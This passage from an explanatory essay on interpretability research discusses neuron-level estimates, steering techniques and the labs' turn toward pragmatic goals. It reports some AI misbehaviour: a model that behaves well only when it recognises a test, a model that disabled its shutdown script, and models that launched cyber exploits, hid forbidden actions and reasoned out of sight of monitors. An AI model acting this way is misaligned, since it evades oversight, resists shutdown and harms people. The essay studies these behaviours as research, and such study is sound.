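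Another recent tool, the Jacobian lens, finds the concepts in a model's middle layers. It measures how small changes at a layer affect what comes later, averaged over many positions in text. Some positions give very noisy results, so Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sorted the activations into clusters and gave little or no weight to the clusters that produced poor readings. Their version more reliably showed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning, though they present it as an early result.

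Simple tools have done well too. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found no misaligned behaviour, apparently because the model recognised the tests. To weaken this recognition, Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and subtracted it as the model ran. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in about 8% of cases. Sparse autoencoders did no better, though the field had spent far more effort on them.

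Cammarata's essay reports the highest interpretability figure for a general model, an estimate for neurons. It treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate halves. In Qwen3-32B, an open language model, it estimates that about 90% of these halves have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons in a language model interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the tools and the models changed between the two estimates. The new estimate is preliminary and depends on how much weak activations count.

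With these two models added, the reported shares still aren't on one scale:

| Model | Learned from | Share explained | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding network | One rule | 95% | Variation in output scores, over every input |
| GPT-2 small | Web text | 87% | Preference for the right name, in template sentences |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Broad mixture | About 25% | Prompts that gave satisfying insight |
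| Qwen3-32B | Broad mixture | About 90% | Halves of neurons with one main job |

Only the first row covers everything the network does. Someone could know the main function of every neuron in Qwen3-32B and still not know how the model adds two numbers.

### Why success might carry over

The case for extrapolating from narrow models to general ones rests on three claims: existing methods can explain single mechanisms, general models consist of many such mechanisms, and the mechanisms stay separate enough for researchers to study them one by one. If so, interpreting a general model requires the same kind of work as interpreting a narrow one, repeated for many more mechanisms.

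The work on GPT-2 small supports the first claim beyond toy networks. The best evidence for the second is that mechanisms recur. Later researchers found that a larger GPT-2 model used many of the same heads to name the colours of objects, and recurrent networks perform many tasks using a few shared motifs. Such reuse would leave far fewer mechanisms to explain than behaviours.

The third claim is the weakest. The tasks Han and colleagues studied looked separable only when the researchers disturbed few neurons. Circuits made of individual neurons also vary so much between prompts that a behaviour may not have one mechanism.

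Cammarata gives a more optimistic account, in which a network short of neurons uses each one for a broader concept instead of packing unrelated concepts together. One neuron responds to all cars, for example, where a larger network has neurons for many kinds of car. Neurons that look incoherent have often broadened step by step. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata trained improved versions of the image model InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable.

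If this is right, extra tasks at a fixed width should make neurons coarser, and a coarse neuron is much easier to describe than one that responds to an arbitrary mixture. This contradicts what toy models of superposition predict for rare features. But the experiment varied the size of the network and kept the training images the same, so it didn't directly test the effect of extra tasks.

### Why it might not

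Researchers choose narrow models because they are easier to analyse. Modular addition has an exact rule, a complete list of inputs and an answer that anyone can check. Algorithmic tasks also tend to produce little superposition, as described earlier. The names task in GPT-2 small has some of the same advantages, since the model does it reliably and researchers can freely swap one name for another, but a behaviour such as giving tactful advice has none of them.

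Explaining one behaviour also leaves the rest of the model unexplained. The circuit for names in GPT-2 small would look the same whether or not the model behaved dangerously on other inputs. In the adding network, the researchers checked every input, so no behaviour was left unexamined.

Suppose a model has 100,000 behaviours and each takes one researcher a day to explain, roughly the time a circuit takes in a weight-sparse transformer. At 250 working days a year, the work would take 400 researcher-years, which a large team could manage. This estimate assumes that the mechanisms don't affect each other. If researchers also had to check every pair for interference, they would have about five billion checks to do. Whether the work is feasible therefore depends largely on the third claim.

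A partial explanation of a model may be enough when researchers know which question to ask. Researchers weakened Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests with almost no knowledge of its circuits, and this repaired an evaluation that had stopped working. The case for partial explanations is less convincing when the goal is to rule out problems nobody has thought of, and Barez and colleagues warn that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly.

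The other reply is that AI can do the work. Google DeepMind says one of the field's successes is that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough to hand over to AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave agents their verbal descriptions of activations and asked them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model. These agents did better than agents with other tools, and could succeed even without seeing the data that had caused the misalignment.

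With agents this capable, producing 100,000 separate explanations now looks possible, but checking them is still hard. The makers of the misaligned model could mark the agents' answers because they knew what was wrong with it. Nobody knows the correct answers for an ordinary model in advance. Even a tiny network that computes XOR has tens of thousands of explanations that pass strict tests, and a faster search would find more of them without showing which to believe. Automation helps most where agents can test an explanation's predictions on new prompts or by changing the model.

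### What the laboratories now aim for

Two of the leading industry teams have moved away from trying to explain whole models. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how the Google DeepMind team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal during 2025. Nanda leads that team and had earlier led the study of the adding network. The team now chooses problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI and measures progress with proxy tasks, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

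Google DeepMind says that models now show behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested, and that ambitious interpretability work had made disappointing progress. One disappointment was its work on sparse autoencoders, which the team spent much of 2024 making more accurate without learning what the gains were useful for. It expected detectors built from readable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't.

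The team also lists obstacles to complete reverse-engineering:

- Superposition, especially when a feature is spread over several layers.
- Errors in dictionaries of features, which show no sign of going away.
- Self-repair, as in GPT-2 small.
- Random sampling, long exchanges and the use of outside tools, which make the algorithm as a whole far more complicated.
- The cost of models designed to be interpretable, which remains too high for the most capable systems.

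This list doesn't include the number of tasks a model learns. Superposition is the closest item, since extra tasks can make it worse. The team also says that it holds research on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard, because these models' quirks may not carry over to frontier models. Its concern is how artificial such models are and how different they are from current systems. Narrowness can't be the objection to GPT-2 small, which learned from a broad mixture of web text.

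One team investigated Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour without needing to look inside the model. It sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, it always complied.

Google DeepMind describes full reverse-engineering as one bet among several and doesn't rule out that it could work with more time. Some readers thought the team had conceded too much. One commenter on the original post of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that judging research by its expected payoff steers people away from fundamental discoveries, whose uses are nearly impossible to foresee. A longtime sceptic of the field replied that the outcome had been entirely foreseeable.

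Anthropic made a similar change over the following year. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of detail.

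One of his reasons is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Another is that models have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. The team is also studying how training in one setting affects behaviour in others.

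Most of these reasons, like most of the obstacles on Google DeepMind's list, would also apply to a narrow model, and none of the reasons is that the models have learned too many tasks. An agent trained only to write software could still reason without writing out its steps, run for hours, call outside tools and compensate when researchers delete some of its parts.
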